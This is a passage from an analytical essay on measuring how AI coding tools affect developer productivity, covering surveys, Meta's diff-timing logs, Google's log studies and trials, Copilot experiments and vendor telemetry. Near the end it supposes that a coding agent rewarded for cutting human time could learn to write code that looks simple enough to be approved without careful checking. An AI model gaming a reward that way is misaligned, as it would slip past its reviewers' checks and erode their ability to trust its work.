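DevEx was also written by people with a commercial interest in surveys. Noda founded and runs DX, a company that sells survey-based measurement of developer productivity. Storey, Forsgren and Greiler advise it, and Orosz is an investor and adviser, which he disclosed in his article. Several of the same people also have ties to the product side. Forsgren, for example, was a vice-president at GitHub when SPACE came out, and she advised on the survey questions in the Copilot study. These ties don't make their advice wrong, but a company reading it should know that the people who recommend surveys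 so warmly are often connected to someone who sells them.

### The McKinsey dispute

In August 2023, the consultancy McKinsey published *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity*, which argued that software was "perennially undermeasured" compared with sales or customer operations, and that executives could no longer accept this. LeadDev's *What McKinsey got wrong about developer productivity* (2023) likened the article's effect on engineers to kicking a hornet's nest.

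McKinsey kept the DORA and SPACE metrics and added four of its own:

- the share of time developers spend in an "inner loop" of coding, building and testing their own work, which it said top companies try to bring up to 70%
- a survey that compares a company's tools and working practices with those of its peers
- an analysis of how much each person contributes to the team's list of tasks
- a score for the skills of the company's developers

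McKinsey reported that nearly 20 companies had adopted the approach, and that early results included a 20% to 30% reduction in customer-reported defects. Customer-reported defects are a better measure than most, but McKinsey described no comparison group, and a company that brings in consultants to overhaul its engineering usually changes several things at once.

Beck and Orosz replied that nearly all of the new metrics measured effort or output. They cited Uber, which gave its engineers a dashboard of such measures. Some managers set monthly targets for the number of code changes, and engineers met them by making each change smaller. Engineers wrote about the same amount of code, but the cost of running automated tests rose.

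McKinsey had itself warned that developers would game a count of commits, so the two sides were closer on this than their tone suggested. They differed more over measuring individuals. In one of McKinsey's success stories, a company found that its best developers were spending "excessive" time on design sessions and coordination between teams, and reorganised so that they could code. Forsgren and Storey would recognise those sessions as the invisible work that makes other people productive. An analysis of individual contributions can't show whether the company gained more from the extra code than it lost in coordination.

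In the second part of the reply, Beck wrote that measuring developer productivity is "not possible". He asked how anyone could calculate how many times more profit Joan created than Harry, when so much depends on colleagues, luck and the act of measuring itself. He thought executives should ask for explanations that make sense to them and then take responsibility for their own judgement. He and Orosz did not think outcomes were safe to measure either. Orosz had worked with a recruiter who got every candidate to sign, apparently by promising some of them bonuses ten times larger than they later received.

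They suggest that each team deliver at least one customer-facing thing a week, along with the business results it has committed to. The weekly target is open to the same objection as McKinsey's metrics, because a team can meet it by splitting one feature over four weeks.

Beck is right about Joan and Harry, but a company can test whether an AI assistant works without comparing individual people, because a randomised trial can estimate the tool's average effect. The company would still have to decide what the extra work is worth, and Beck's objection still mostly applies to that decision.

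### Atlassian's vanishing hours

Atlassian's surveys are a good test of how far to trust developers' estimates of the time they save. In the 2025 survey, 68% of developers said generative AI saved them more than ten hours a week. A year later, although AI models had improved enormously, the share was 26% according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), or 25% according to Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026).

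Chance can't explain this difference. If both samples were random, the margin of error on the difference would be less than four percentage points with samples of this size.

In March 2025 Atlassian surveyed 1,750 developers and 1,750 managers in the United States, Australia, France, Germany, Britain and India. In 2026 it surveyed more than 1,100 professionals and about 400 leaders around the world. A different mix of countries or kinds of developer could account for part of the fall. The lower proportion of managers does not explain it, because the 68% came from developers alone and 70% of managers gave a similar answer for their teams.

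The wording could account for more. In 2025 Atlassian asked how many hours people saved on "manual tasks". A developer who saves 12 hours of writing and spends five extra hours checking the result could truthfully answer 12. If a later question led her to think about her whole week, she would answer seven and drop below the line, even though her work had not changed. Inside IT does not quote the 2026 question, but the other answers it reports fit this explanation. In 2026, 87% agreed that AI helped them write and deliver code faster, while 65% reported extra work reviewing AI-generated code. Inside IT also reports that 72% saw more friction in the development process than before AI, and InfoQ reports that 28% saw noticeably less. These figures total 100%, so the 72% may include people who noticed no change.

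Atlassian had already compared mismatched questions the year before. *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*, which presents results for the company's own AI coding tool, reports that the share of developers saving any time rose from 38% in 2024 to 99% in 2025. The 2024 question asked how much AI tools improved productivity, and the 38% includes only developers who answered "moderately", "very" or "extremely", leaving out another 32% who answered "slightly". The 99% is the share who reported saving at least four hours a week in 2025. Forsgren's rule for comparing surveys is that the wording can't change unless someone runs rigorous statistical tests on the new version.

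The 2025 answers were hard to believe. Taking the middle of each answer range gives an average saving of about 15 hours a week, which would mean developers were doing 55 hours of work in 40. More than a fifth claimed to save over 20 hours. Gains that large should have been obvious in what companies shipped, but DORA's survey a few months later found only a modest link between AI and delivery throughput.

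The fall from 68% to 26% also doesn't show how much the typical saving shrank. In 2025, 46% of developers chose the range from 11 to 20 hours. If nearly all of them were saving about 11 hours, a loss of two hours each would account for the whole drop. If their savings were spread evenly across the range, the same drop would require a loss of nearly ten hours each.

Some of the decline may be real, because more AI-written code means more code to review. Some may come from developers' changing sense of what is normal. Noda describes how people answer a survey question: they understand it, retrieve relevant memories, form a judgement, and then fit that judgement to one of the options. Developers have few memories to draw on when estimating hours saved, and after another year with AI tools they will remember even less about how long the work used to take. The two surveys are therefore poor evidence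 that AI became less useful, and they more strongly support the conclusion that the 68% was never a reliable measure of hours. An AI lab that polls its staff about their uplift, as Anthropic has done, is asking for the same kind of estimate.

Developers may also have reasons to exaggerate how much AI helps them. In the 2026 survey, 60% of employees said their leaders treated AI use as an indicator of productivity, which gives anyone worried about a performance review a motive to sound enthusiastic. Records of how long developers spend on each change would avoid both this bias and errors of memory, but a company would still need to know how long the same change would have taken without AI.

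## Time logs at Google and Meta

Google and Meta use tool logs to measure how long engineers' work takes, so engineers don't have to recall it from memory. Both companies built their systems before AI agents were common, mainly to test whether changes to their own tools and rules saved time.

Meta had been testing its internal tools much less rigorously than its products. When it changes a product, it often gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. According to the software vendor Aviator, it historically relied on surveys and expert judgement to evaluate tools that only its engineers use.

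### How Meta times a code change

*What's DAT?* (Beller, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes diff authoring time (DAT), the time people actively spend on one diff (Meta's name for a pull request). DAT replaced two older measures. One divided an engineer's coding time over some period by the number of diffs she published, so it couldn't separate a hard diff from an easy one. The other ran from the start of coding until the diff was merged, so it included waiting, and it counted an hour twice if an engineer had two diffs open.

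Suppose an engineer at Meta is fixing a rule that rejects valid postcodes. Her diff authoring time builds up like this:

1. Her operating system records which program is in front and whether she is using the mouse or keyboard. She edits code from 9:00 to 9:40, gets a coffee, and edits again from 10:00 to 10:20. The 20 idle minutes don't count.
2. At 10:20 she commits her work. The system assigns the editing sessions since her last commit to this new one, which gives it 60 minutes.
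3. She tries another idea for ten minutes but never commits it. Those minutes don't count either, because DAT covers only work that ends up in a diff.
4. Just before 9:00 she spent three minutes in a database tool that has no connection to the version-control system. A separate rule adds a few minutes of activity before a matched session if it took place in an approved coding tool, which brings the total to 63.
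5. The version-control system lists the commits that belong to the diff, and Meta adds up their times. If she later spends 15 minutes on a reviewer's corrections, the diff's total becomes 78 minutes.

A person can have only one program in the foreground at a time, so no minute counts towards two diffs and Meta can add the times together. The totals are deliberately low because they leave out meetings, whiteboard work and thinking away from the keyboard. Meta also bars managers from using the data in performance reviews, which removes an obvious motive for gaming it.

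Researchers checked the measure by recording engineers' screens during work on about 20 diffs and timing every action by hand. The computed times were within 5% of the hand-timed ones on average. When the two disagreed, the recording often showed that the hand timing was wrong, because engineers sometimes switched tasks in less than a second. The researchers used these comparisons to adjust the system's settings, so its accuracy on new diffs may be somewhat lower.

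They then asked engineers who had just finished a diff how long it had taken. Across 968 diffs, the answers were slightly higher than the logged times, as expected, since DAT leaves out time away from the computer. DAT now covers more than 95% of eligible diffs. LeadDev gave an earlier figure of 87%, with an average of 50 minutes per diff.

This is good evidence that Meta can time the writing of a diff, but the time doesn't measure whether the diff was worth writing. The average is also hard to interpret if diffs change size, so Meta's studies adjust for size. At the company with the doubling target, for example, pull requests got longer, which could have raised the time each one took even if everyone was working faster.

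### Meta's three case studies

Beller and colleagues report that Meta has used DAT in more than 20 projects, and they describe three. The first is a controlled experiment on mocks, the fake components that developers often substitute for real ones, such as databases, when testing code. Meta's old mocks could return any type of data, so a developer might not find out that she had broken a test until the full set of tests ran. With the new typed mocks, her editor flags the error while she is still writing.

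Meta could automatically convert 82% of the places that used the old mocks. It converted a random half of these and compared about 10,000 diffs over three weeks in 2024. Diffs in converted files took 14% less time, and those that changed four files or fewer took 19% to 24% less.

The randomisation is a strength, but the comparison group seems to include files from the other 18%, which used mocks in unconventional ways. If those files are also harder to work on, some of the 14% isn't due to the new mocks. Meta could have avoided this by comparing only files that it could convert.

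The second study concerns React, Meta's framework for building user interfaces. Developers used to write extra code to stop React from redrawing parts of a page that had not changed. A new compiler now prevents this redrawing automatically. Diffs that relied on the compiler took 33% less time than diffs with the handwritten code, after adjusting for lines of code, the engineer's time at the company and other factors.

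Nobody assigned the compiler at random, so the teams that used it may have been faster anyway. The adjustment for lines of code could bias the result the other way, because the compiler makes code shorter. A 50-line diff that uses it may do as much as a 100-line diff that doesn't, so comparing diffs of equal length would hide some of the time saved.

The third study estimates how much time Meta saves when engineers write code once and use it in several apps. In its made-up example, a shared diff takes one hour and serves Facebook and Instagram on both iPhone and Android. Separate diffs of similar size average 0.9 hours on iPhone and 0.6 on Android, so writing one for each app on each platform would take three hours, two more than the shared diff. The study applies this method to about 50,000 diffs and estimates a time saving of more than 50%.

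This is the weakest of the three results. It assumes that Meta would have built every version separately, but it might have skipped some. It also assumes that the fourth version takes as long as an unrelated diff of the same size, but by then the engineers would have solved most of the problem.

Other studies with DAT found that small improvements to a tool's interface often had no significant effect. Engineers' times vary so much that a small gain is hard to detect, which limits DAT's usefulness for judging minor updates to an AI assistant.

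### Google's goals, signals and metrics

Google's researchers start by asking whether a measurement would change anyone's decision. In *Measuring Engineering Productivity*, Jaspan explains the method using "readability", a certificate that Google engineers earn in a programming language after experienced colleagues check their code for style and good practice. Hundreds of engineers spent time on these reviews, and some people saw the process as hazing. The team running it promised to abolish it if the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks. Jaspan writes that most proposed studies fail at this stage because the people asking for them would not change their plans after a bad result.

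If a study passes, the researchers write down goals, then signals that would show whether Google had met them, and then metrics. One goal of readability was that engineers should finish work faster. One signal was that certified engineers' changes would be quicker to review, and one metric was the median review time in the logs. Starting with goals discourages people from using whatever is easiest to count. Agreeing on the metrics in advance also makes it harder to switch to more flattering ones after seeing the results.

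The goals have to cover code quality, attention, mental effort, speed and satisfaction, unless a category clearly doesn't apply. Improving one can harm another. To illustrate this, one of Jaspan's colleagues offered to make code review extremely fast by getting rid of it. Google had no metric for code quality that the researchers trusted, so they asked engineers to rate their own code.

They also check their logs against what engineers tell them. Google once calculated how long engineers typically waited for a build, the step that turns source code into a working program. When researchers sent a short survey to people who, according to the logs, had just started a build, some replied that they hadn't. Automated tools had started those builds in the background and nobody was waiting for them, so Google removed them from the metric. Jaspan adds that when Google's logs conflict with what engineers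 report, the logs have routinely turned out to be measuring the wrong thing. Forsgren said much the same about surveys.

### Merging the logs

The log data come from InSession, a system that combines records from dozens of tools, including editors, code review, email and calendars. Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues described it in 2020 in *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs*. InSession separates actions that an engineer takes, such as clicking a button, from events that happen on her behalf, such as a scheduled job. It then groups her actions into sessions. Two actions belong to the same session if they happen on the same day, concern the same task and are no more than about ten minutes apart.

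The researchers tested the logs against diaries that 25 engineers kept for a day, scoring agreement from −1 to 1. Agreement was 0.81 for reviewing time and 0.69 for coding time. It was only 0.45 for development time, which covers every kind of development activity, so the broadest measure was the least reliable.

Better logging can also look like a change in engineers' behaviour. After Google began recording when engineers switched to and from the code review tool, measured reviewing time rose by about two hours per engineer per week.

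To study readability certification, the researchers analysed more than 200,000 code reviews. After authors were certified, reviewers spent 4.5% less time on their C++ changes, with no clear difference for Java. Authors also spent about 10% less time responding to comments in both languages. Google kept the certification process. The researchers had to assume that changes were equally good before and after certification, because InSession doesn't measure quality.

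### Following the same engineers over time

Google cannot randomise everything that might affect productivity. For example, it can't give half its engineers bad code to work on. *What Improves Developer Productivity at Google?* (Cheng, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a survey that goes to the same engineers every nine months. It combines two sets of answers from 2,139 people with their logs to examine how 39 factors were related to how productive they felt.

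Suppose Ana always rates her productivity a point higher than Ben does because she is more cheerful. A single survey might mistake her cheerfulness for an effect of her better code. The researchers' model gives each engineer a fixed personal level to deal with this:

rating = personal level + company-wide level at the time + *b* × code quality + error

Subtracting each person's first answers from their second gives

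change in rating = company-wide change + *b* × change in code quality + error

Ana's extra point is in both of her ratings, so it cancels out. The same goes for her education and anything else about her that stays the same, even if nobody has measured it.

Sixteen of the 39 factors had a statistically significant link to productivity. The researchers used a lenient threshold that about four of 39 unrelated factors would pass by chance, but five of the 16 also passed a much stricter one. Satisfaction with the quality of the project's code had the strongest link. A change from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied" was associated with a 10.5% rise in self-rated productivity. Time spent in meetings showed no link.

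The method can't remove differences that change between surveys. Cheng and colleagues give the example of one engineer gaining a mentor while another loses one. An engineer having a bad month may also rate both her code and herself lower.

In a second analysis, of 3,389 engineers, the researchers used logs to test whether better code came before faster work. Active coding time per change fell 10% after the same improvement in satisfaction. They found no sign that faster work led to better code. But they measured code quality from the third quarter of 2018 to the second quarter of 2019, and coding time from the third quarter of 2018 to the third quarter of 2019. The periods mostly overlap, so this is weaker evidence about which came first than it appears.

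The study also compared self-rated productivity with the logs. A model using six log measures, including active coding time and number of changes, identified 99% of the engineers who called themselves productive, and 83% of its "productive" labels were correct. These figures alone don't show that the logs predict self-rated productivity. A model that labeled everyone productive would identify 100% of those engineers, and 83% of its labels would also be correct if about 83% of all the engineers rated themselves productive.

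If Google gives every engineer a better AI assistant in the same month, the model cannot separate the gain from other company-wide changes. It can estimate the benefit only from differences in how much people use the assistant, and people may use it more because their work has changed.

### Google's trial of AI features

A randomised trial avoids this problem. For *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) asked 96 Google engineers in the summer of 2024 to each add the same service, which logged messages from a fictional product, starting from ten files and 474 lines of code. Half could use three AI features: code completion, a tool that adjusted pasted code to fit its new surroundings, and one that edited code from written instructions. The other half had to switch them off.

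Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for those without it. After adjusting for seniority and other differences between engineers, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the trial is compatible with both a very large benefit and none. The difference was statistically significant only before the adjustment.

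A 21% cut in time means an engineer could do about 27% more of the same work in an hour. But the task was artificial, and success meant passing the tests, so the trial didn't show whether the code would be easy to maintain. Some engineers in the comparison group also had to work without features they normally used, which may have slowed them down. The tools are now two years old, and none resembled the agents engineers use today, so the 21% is mostly of historical interest.

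### Google's velocity figure

In a 2025 interview, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the most important metric was how much AI had increased the company's engineering velocity, and put the increase at about 10%. He called the increase tough to measure and didn't explain how Google calculated it. If the figure refers to time saved, it equals about four hours in a 40-hour week. If it refers to how many changes engineers merge, Google would have to estimate how many they would have merged without AI.

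The 10% fits the trial reasonably well. If engineers spend 30% of their week coding, as the SAP developers estimated, cutting that time by 21% frees about 6% of the week and raises output by about 7%. The same cut would raise output by 10% if coding took up 43% of the week.

These percentages are only loosely comparable, though. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, 84 of 128 organisational and process measures concern time. But studies define and report time so differently that the reviewers could usually compare only whether it went up or down.

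Google has disclosed more about how much of its code AI writes. According to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), the share rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026. The share can't be converted into a gain in speed, since an engineer may spend as long checking AI's code as she would have spent writing her own. It also can't rise above 100%, however much more productive engineers become. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reported in October that Pichai, Google's CEO, now considers the share irrelevant and that Google tracks productivity and quality instead.

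### When agents work in the background

Pichai also told Semafor's readers, in effect, why time logs are becoming harder to use: Google's engineers now supervise teams of agents.

 This breaks the link between an engineer's hours at the keyboard and both the work done and the time it takes.

Suppose an engineer takes 50 minutes to write a diff by hand. With an agent, she spends 5 minutes writing instructions, the agent runs for 60 minutes, and she spends 10 minutes checking the result.

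| | By hand | Agent runs while she works on another diff | Agent runs while she scrolls through its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her active time on this diff | 50 minutes | 15 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Time from start to finish | 50 minutes | 75 minutes | 75 minutes |

The agent does the same work in both cases, but diff authoring time (DAT) rises by 50% if the developer watches it work and falls by 70% if she does something else while she waits. Beller and colleagues expected slow agents to make DAT worse at first, as happens here when she watches. METR had similar trouble timing developers who ran several agents at once.

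Agents also interfere with Meta's experiments. Timing individual diffs allows a comparison between diffs the same engineer writes with and without a new tool. But if she writes one diff by hand while an agent works on another, the agent's interruptions may slow down the handwritten one and make the agent look better by comparison.

The rule that matches editing sessions to commits could also fail, because it treats the typing before a commit as work on that commit. If an agent commits its own changes in an engineer's workspace, the rule could assign an hour of the engineer's unrelated typing to the agent's diff.

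InSession, as Jaspan and colleagues described it in 2020, would count only the engineer's own actions and leave out an agent's background work. Even the engineer's actions could be misleading because of the ten-minute rule. If she clicks on the agent's window every 8 minutes for 48 minutes, and does nothing else that the tools record, the clicks form one 48-minute session. If she clicks every 12 minutes, they form five sessions with almost no duration. Ignoring automated builds made sense when Google wanted to know how long engineers waited, but ignoring agents would hide much of the work that agents now do.

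One alternative is to count the agent's time as well. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions with agents, counts any period when either the agent or the user is active, leaves out pauses of more than two minutes, and divides the total by the number of lines committed. However, an hour of computer time costs much less than an hour of an engineer's time, and dividing by lines of code makes longer programs look more efficient.

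A company also needs to count the time other people spend on agents' output. The survey in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) asked engineers how many hours their own AI tools had saved them, which left out the time they spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. Meta's DAT records authors' and reviewers' time separately, so the company can check whether time saved by authors has become extra work for reviewers. Time logs don't measure how tiring the work is. In the same survey, 31% of technical staff who used agents reported a higher mental load because of them, and 51% a lower one.

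Neither company appears to have published a replacement for these measures. In the April 2026 version of their paper, Beller and colleagues still define DAT as active human time, though they plan to extend it to documents and other tasks. They also suggest using it to train coding agents, which would make Goodhart's law a serious problem. An agent rewarded for reducing human time could learn to write code that looks simple enough to approve without careful checking.

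## Pull request counts in company trials and vendor data

Few companies can time their engineers' work as closely as Google and Meta do, but nearly all can count merged pull requests, because the service that hosts their code already keeps the records. Many of the best-known figures on AI and software productivity therefore come from this count. Economists have used it in randomised trials of GitHub Copilot, and the analytics companies Faros and DX use it to track their customers. The trials are much better evidence of what caused a change in the count, but in both the trials and the vendor data, one pull request may represent more work than another.

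### One task, three pull requests

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers save a delivery address. A developer writes 300 lines of code and submits them as one pull request. The review takes three hours, and one fault still reaches customers.

She could instead submit the same 300 lines as three pull requests of 100 lines each, one for the database, one for the server and one for the page customers see. Each review takes 1.2 hours, because the reviewer needs a little time to orient herself in each one. The same fault still gets through review.

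| | One pull request | Three pull requests | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 1 | 1 | None |
| Pull requests merged | 1 | 3 | +200% |
| Lines per pull request | 300 | 100 | −67% |
| Review time per pull request | 3 hours | 1.2 hours | −60% |
| Total review time | 3 hours | 3.6 hours | +20% |
| Faults per pull request | 1 | 0.33 | −67% |

Customers get the same feature with the same fault, and the reviewer does more work. A dashboard that reports everything per pull request would show triple the output, faster reviews and better quality.

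Splitting can still be a good idea, since small changes are easier to understand and undo. In *AI in engineering*, a DX podcast from 2026, the researcher Brian Houck says he likes the metric partly because gaming it means following good practice. That makes gaming less harmful, but the count is still wrong by a factor of three.

AI can also lower the pull request count. If an assistant makes it easy to write three features at once, and the automated tests take an hour to run, a developer may well put all three into one pull request. Anyone reading a pull request count should check whether the size of pull requests changed too.

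### The Copilot trials

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three trials that companies ran to help them decide whether to adopt GitHub Copilot. After exclusions, the trials covered 4,867 developers. Two of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Electronics manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
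| Trial period | September 2022 to April 2023 | July to December 2023 | September to October 2023 |
| Developers analysed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
| Who got access | A random half | A random 61% | Everyone, in random order over about six weeks |
| Weekly pull requests per developer beforehand | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Estimated effect of using Copilot | +27% | +18% | +54% |
| 95% confidence interval | +2% to +53% | −19% to +55% | −30% to +138% |

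Cui and colleagues combined the three results into an average of 26%, giving more weight to the more precise ones. By their formula, Microsoft's trial gets about 64% of the weight and the manufacturer's only 6%, although the manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers. The manufacturer's trial was imprecise because the last teams got access only about six weeks after the first, which left little time to compare teams with and without access.

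The 26% figure therefore mostly reflects results at Microsoft, where a gain of that size would mean about one extra pull request per developer every four or five weeks.

#### Access and use

The companies randomly chose who could use Copilot, but they couldn't make anyone use it. Two weeks into Microsoft's trial, only 8.5% of the invited developers had signed up. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5% within two weeks.

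Comparing everyone who was invited with everyone who was not avoids the selection effect that the trial was supposed to remove, which comparing users with non-users would bring back. However, the invited group includes many people who ignored the email. In the first 29 weeks, Microsoft's invited developers merged 3.9% more pull requests than the others. This difference measures the effect of offering the tool to staff, and is a much weaker guide to its effect on someone who uses it.

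To estimate the effect of use, Cui and colleagues treat the invitation as an instrument, meaning something that changes who uses the tool but affects output in no other way. The calculation is essentially a division:

effect of use = effect of invitation / difference in the share of people using the tool

The Microsoft results imply that, averaged over the 29 weeks, the share using Copilot was about 18 percentage points higher in the invited group. If those additional users produced the whole 3.9% gain, they gained 3.9% / 0.18, or about 22%, on average.

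The estimate is valid only if the invitation had no effect on people who didn't use Copilot. That seems reasonable at Microsoft, where the company sent a few emails. It is less certain at Accenture, where invited developers could attend a training session and their managers encouraged them to use the tool. If the extra attention made people work harder, the estimate of Copilot's effect would include the result of that extra work. The estimate also applies only to developers who start using the tool when invited. Around 30% to 40% of developers in the three trials never tried it, and it might have helped them less.

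#### Why the interval is so wide

The 95% confidence interval for the combined estimate runs from about 6% to 46%, which is very wide for a study of nearly 5,000 people. This is mostly because the weekly counts vary so much. Microsoft's developers completed no pull requests in 63% of weeks, while the highest count for one developer in one week was 892, presumably because of automation. The gain at Microsoft was about a seventh of the standard deviation of the weekly counts, so it is hard to distinguish from normal variation.

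Low take-up increases the uncertainty further, because the division that converts a 3.9% effect of the invitation into a 22% effect of use also raises the standard error from 3.8 percentage points to 22. The estimate for use was compatible with anything from a large loss to a very large gain.

Cui and colleagues got a more precise estimate by giving more weight to the weeks when use differed most between the two groups. At Microsoft, these were the weeks in March 2023 between the reminders and the end of the trial. This is sensible, since weeks when almost nobody uses the tool provide almost no information about its effect. But without the weighting, the combined estimate falls to 19%, with an interval from −11% to 48%, so the claim that Copilot had any effect depends on the weighting. The researchers registered the study only after the trials had taken place, so they had not committed to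 this method beforehand.

Accenture had run an earlier trial but abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. Among the remaining 204 developers, Copilot users merged an estimated 39% fewer pull requests, with an error almost as large as the estimate. Including this trial lowers the combined figure from 26% to 21%.

The researchers also tried difference-in-differences, the method that He and colleagues used, which needs no randomisation. This gave 8% at Microsoft, compared with 27% from the randomised comparison, and 53% at Accenture, compared with 18%. The intervals are wide enough for chance to explain both gaps. Still, a company that relied on this method alone could not have told whether its estimate was too high or too low.

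#### Seniority and quality

At Microsoft, junior developers who used Copilot merged an estimated 40% more pull requests, and senior developers 7% more. This difference is one of the weaker findings by Cui and colleagues, although their abstract highlights the greater gains of less experienced developers. If Copilot helped both groups equally, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about 13% of the time.

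The count would also miss any saved time that senior developers spent on reviewing code or planning new systems.

Newer evidence suggests that the gap has closed, if it ever existed. daily.dev's *AI assisted engineering Q1 2026 impact report* summarises DX's data from more than 400 companies, in which junior engineers reported saving 4.9 hours a week with AI and the most senior engineers reported saving 4.8. These are developers' own estimates, so they have the same weakness as Atlassian's.

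The trials provide little information about quality. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of the pull requests they looked at, which is mildly encouraging. At Accenture, Copilot users ran 92% more builds, but the share that succeeded fell by 17%. They may have been accepting suggestions and compiling the code to see whether it worked. This isn't necessarily bad, since a failed build may waste only a few seconds, but it makes the number of builds a bad measure of output.

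### From code completion to agents

The Copilot that these companies tested in 2022 and 2023 suggested code while a developer typed. Today's agents can write and test a whole change, so the 26% figure for code completion isn't a sound basis for forecasting their effect.

The trials would be hard to repeat with agents. Microsoft ended its trial early because developers in the comparison group asked for Copilot, even though most people had not yet used such a tool. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports that the developers most enthusiastic about AI now refuse to work without it. DX found that 95% of developers at its client companies used AI in the second quarter of 2026, and that some of the other 5% were also merging AI-generated code.

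Evidence about agents therefore comes mostly from companies' own records. He and colleagues' study of the company with the doubling target, among the most careful, estimates the effect on merged pull requests at between 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that monthly merged changes at Spotify more than doubled. That figure has no comparison group, but the increase led Spotify to review its testing, monitoring and ability to undo faulty releases.

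Houck mentions two further studies. A recent one from Microsoft found that AI use causes some of the rise in pull requests. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that very little AI-written code reaches deployment. Both findings could be true, since a developer can merge far more changes while users see only slightly more new software.

Overall, the estimates for agents are larger than the 26% estimate for code completion, but they are less reliable because nobody assigned the agents at random.

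### Faros's 2025 telemetry

Faros sells software that combines data from companies' code repositories, task trackers and incident systems. In July 2025 it published *The AI Productivity Paradox Report 2025*, which covers more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Its main findings were:

- developers completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests
- pull requests took 91% longer to review and were 154% larger
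- bugs per developer rose by 9%
- at the level of whole companies, AI adoption had no significant correlation with throughput, the DORA metrics or quality

Faros's first figures compare each team with itself over time, although Faros describes them as results for "developers on teams with high AI adoption", which sounds like a comparison between teams that use AI a lot and teams that don't. For each team, Faros calculated how much each metric changed between the two quarters with the lowest AI use and the two with the highest. It also calculated rank correlations, which show whether a metric tends to be higher when AI use is higher, and published only the metrics that had data from at least six companies and passed a test of statistical significance.

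Comparing a team with itself removes lasting differences between teams. But AI use rose almost everywhere during these two years, so most teams' low-use quarters came before their high-use quarters, and the comparison is largely between 2023 or 2024 and 2025. Unlike He and colleagues, Faros doesn't subtract the change among people whose AI use stayed the same, so the change it reports alongside AI use also includes the effects of anything else that improved in the meantime.

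Publishing only the significant results also tends to exaggerate them, because a small real change in a metric is more likely to reach statistical significance if chance has made it look bigger.

#### Why did companies not gain?

Faros attributes the missing delivery gains to a review bottleneck, in which developers write code faster than reviewers can review it and the time saved is lost in the queue. This is consistent with the 91% increase in review time and with the bottleneck calculation. But a pull request has to pass review before it can be merged, so the number of merged pull requests could not have nearly doubled if review were limiting the flow of work. Slower reviews delayed each change, but they can't explain why almost twice as many merged changes led to no more delivery. The obstacle would have to come later, in testing or release.

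Another possibility is that each pull request was worth less. The figures imply about 64% more pull requests per task. Splitting work up, as in the delivery-address example, wouldn't explain this by itself, because it makes pull requests smaller and these were two and a half times as large. Multiplying the figures gives roughly four times as much code per task, though this is only a rough guide because averages from different teams don't multiply exactly and some tasks involve no code. Developers may have been taking on more ambitious tasks, or AI may have been writing 400 lines where 100 would do. If it was mostly the latter, the number of pull requests would have doubled without much benefit, and the 21% rise in tasks would be the better estimate.

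Selection could also explain some of the team-level gains. Faros found that engineers who had recently joined a company used AI the most. New hires usually merge more pull requests as they learn the code, with or without AI. A team that hired three people in 2024 would show both rising AI use and rising output a year later.

Uneven adoption and a small sample may explain the missing company-level gain. Only some teams used AI heavily, and most companies had reached widespread use only in the previous two or three quarters. If half the teams at a company complete 21% more tasks and the rest don't change, the company gains about 10%, which is easy to miss. A comparison between companies also has far fewer data points than one between 1,255 teams. With only six companies, Faros's minimum for reporting a metric, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 out of a possible 1 to count as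 significant. The lack of a significant correlation therefore doesn't show that there was no gain, though people who quote the report often assume it does.

Faros also says that AI-assisted code was getting "buggier", but that depends on whether bugs are counted per developer, per task or per pull request. Bugs per developer rose by 9%, but developers completed 21% more tasks, so bugs per task fell by about 10%. Bugs per pull request fell by about 45%. The 9% rise matters to a company that cares about the total number of bugs that reach its customers, but it isn't evidence that the code itself got worse.

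### The 242% rise in incidents

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses the same method on a larger set of customers, covering 22,000 developers and more than 4,000 teams. Its most quoted finding is that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% as teams moved from low to high AI use. An incident is an outage, a security event or another failure in a system that users depend on. Faros divides incidents by merged pull requests and compares the ratio in each team's two lowest-use quarters with that in its two highest-use quarters.

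The 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request doesn't fit well with two other figures in the same report. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, and merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%. If teams stayed about the same size, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36% (1.579 / 1.162 = 1.36). For a 242.7% rise, the number of pull requests would have had to fall by more than half.

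The three figures may come from different sets of teams, since not every company records incidents. Averaging percentage changes across teams could also produce the gap. For example, one team might go from one incident per 100 pull requests to six, a rise of 500%, while another goes from 20 to 17, a fall of 15%. The average change is +242.5%, but if each team merges 100 pull requests in both periods, total incidents rise only from 21 to 23, or about 10%. Faros says it excluded outliers, which would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. The bug figures are much more consistent, since the 54% rise in bugs per developer implies a rise of about 33% per pull request, close to the 28.7% that Faros reports.

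The report also says that the probability of an incident per merged pull request has more than tripled. Faros corrected this in *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026*, calling the figure "a ratio, not a probability" because one pull request can be linked to several incidents and not every incident comes from the latest change. Pull requests were also 51% larger on average, and larger changes can contain more faults. Faros plans to examine whether the rise in bugs and incidents remains after adjusting for size.

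A 58% rise in monthly incidents would still be a serious problem, and DORA's surveys also link AI adoption to less stable software. An increase in risk is therefore believable, but the 242.7% figure is a poor measure of how much riskier a typical change has become.

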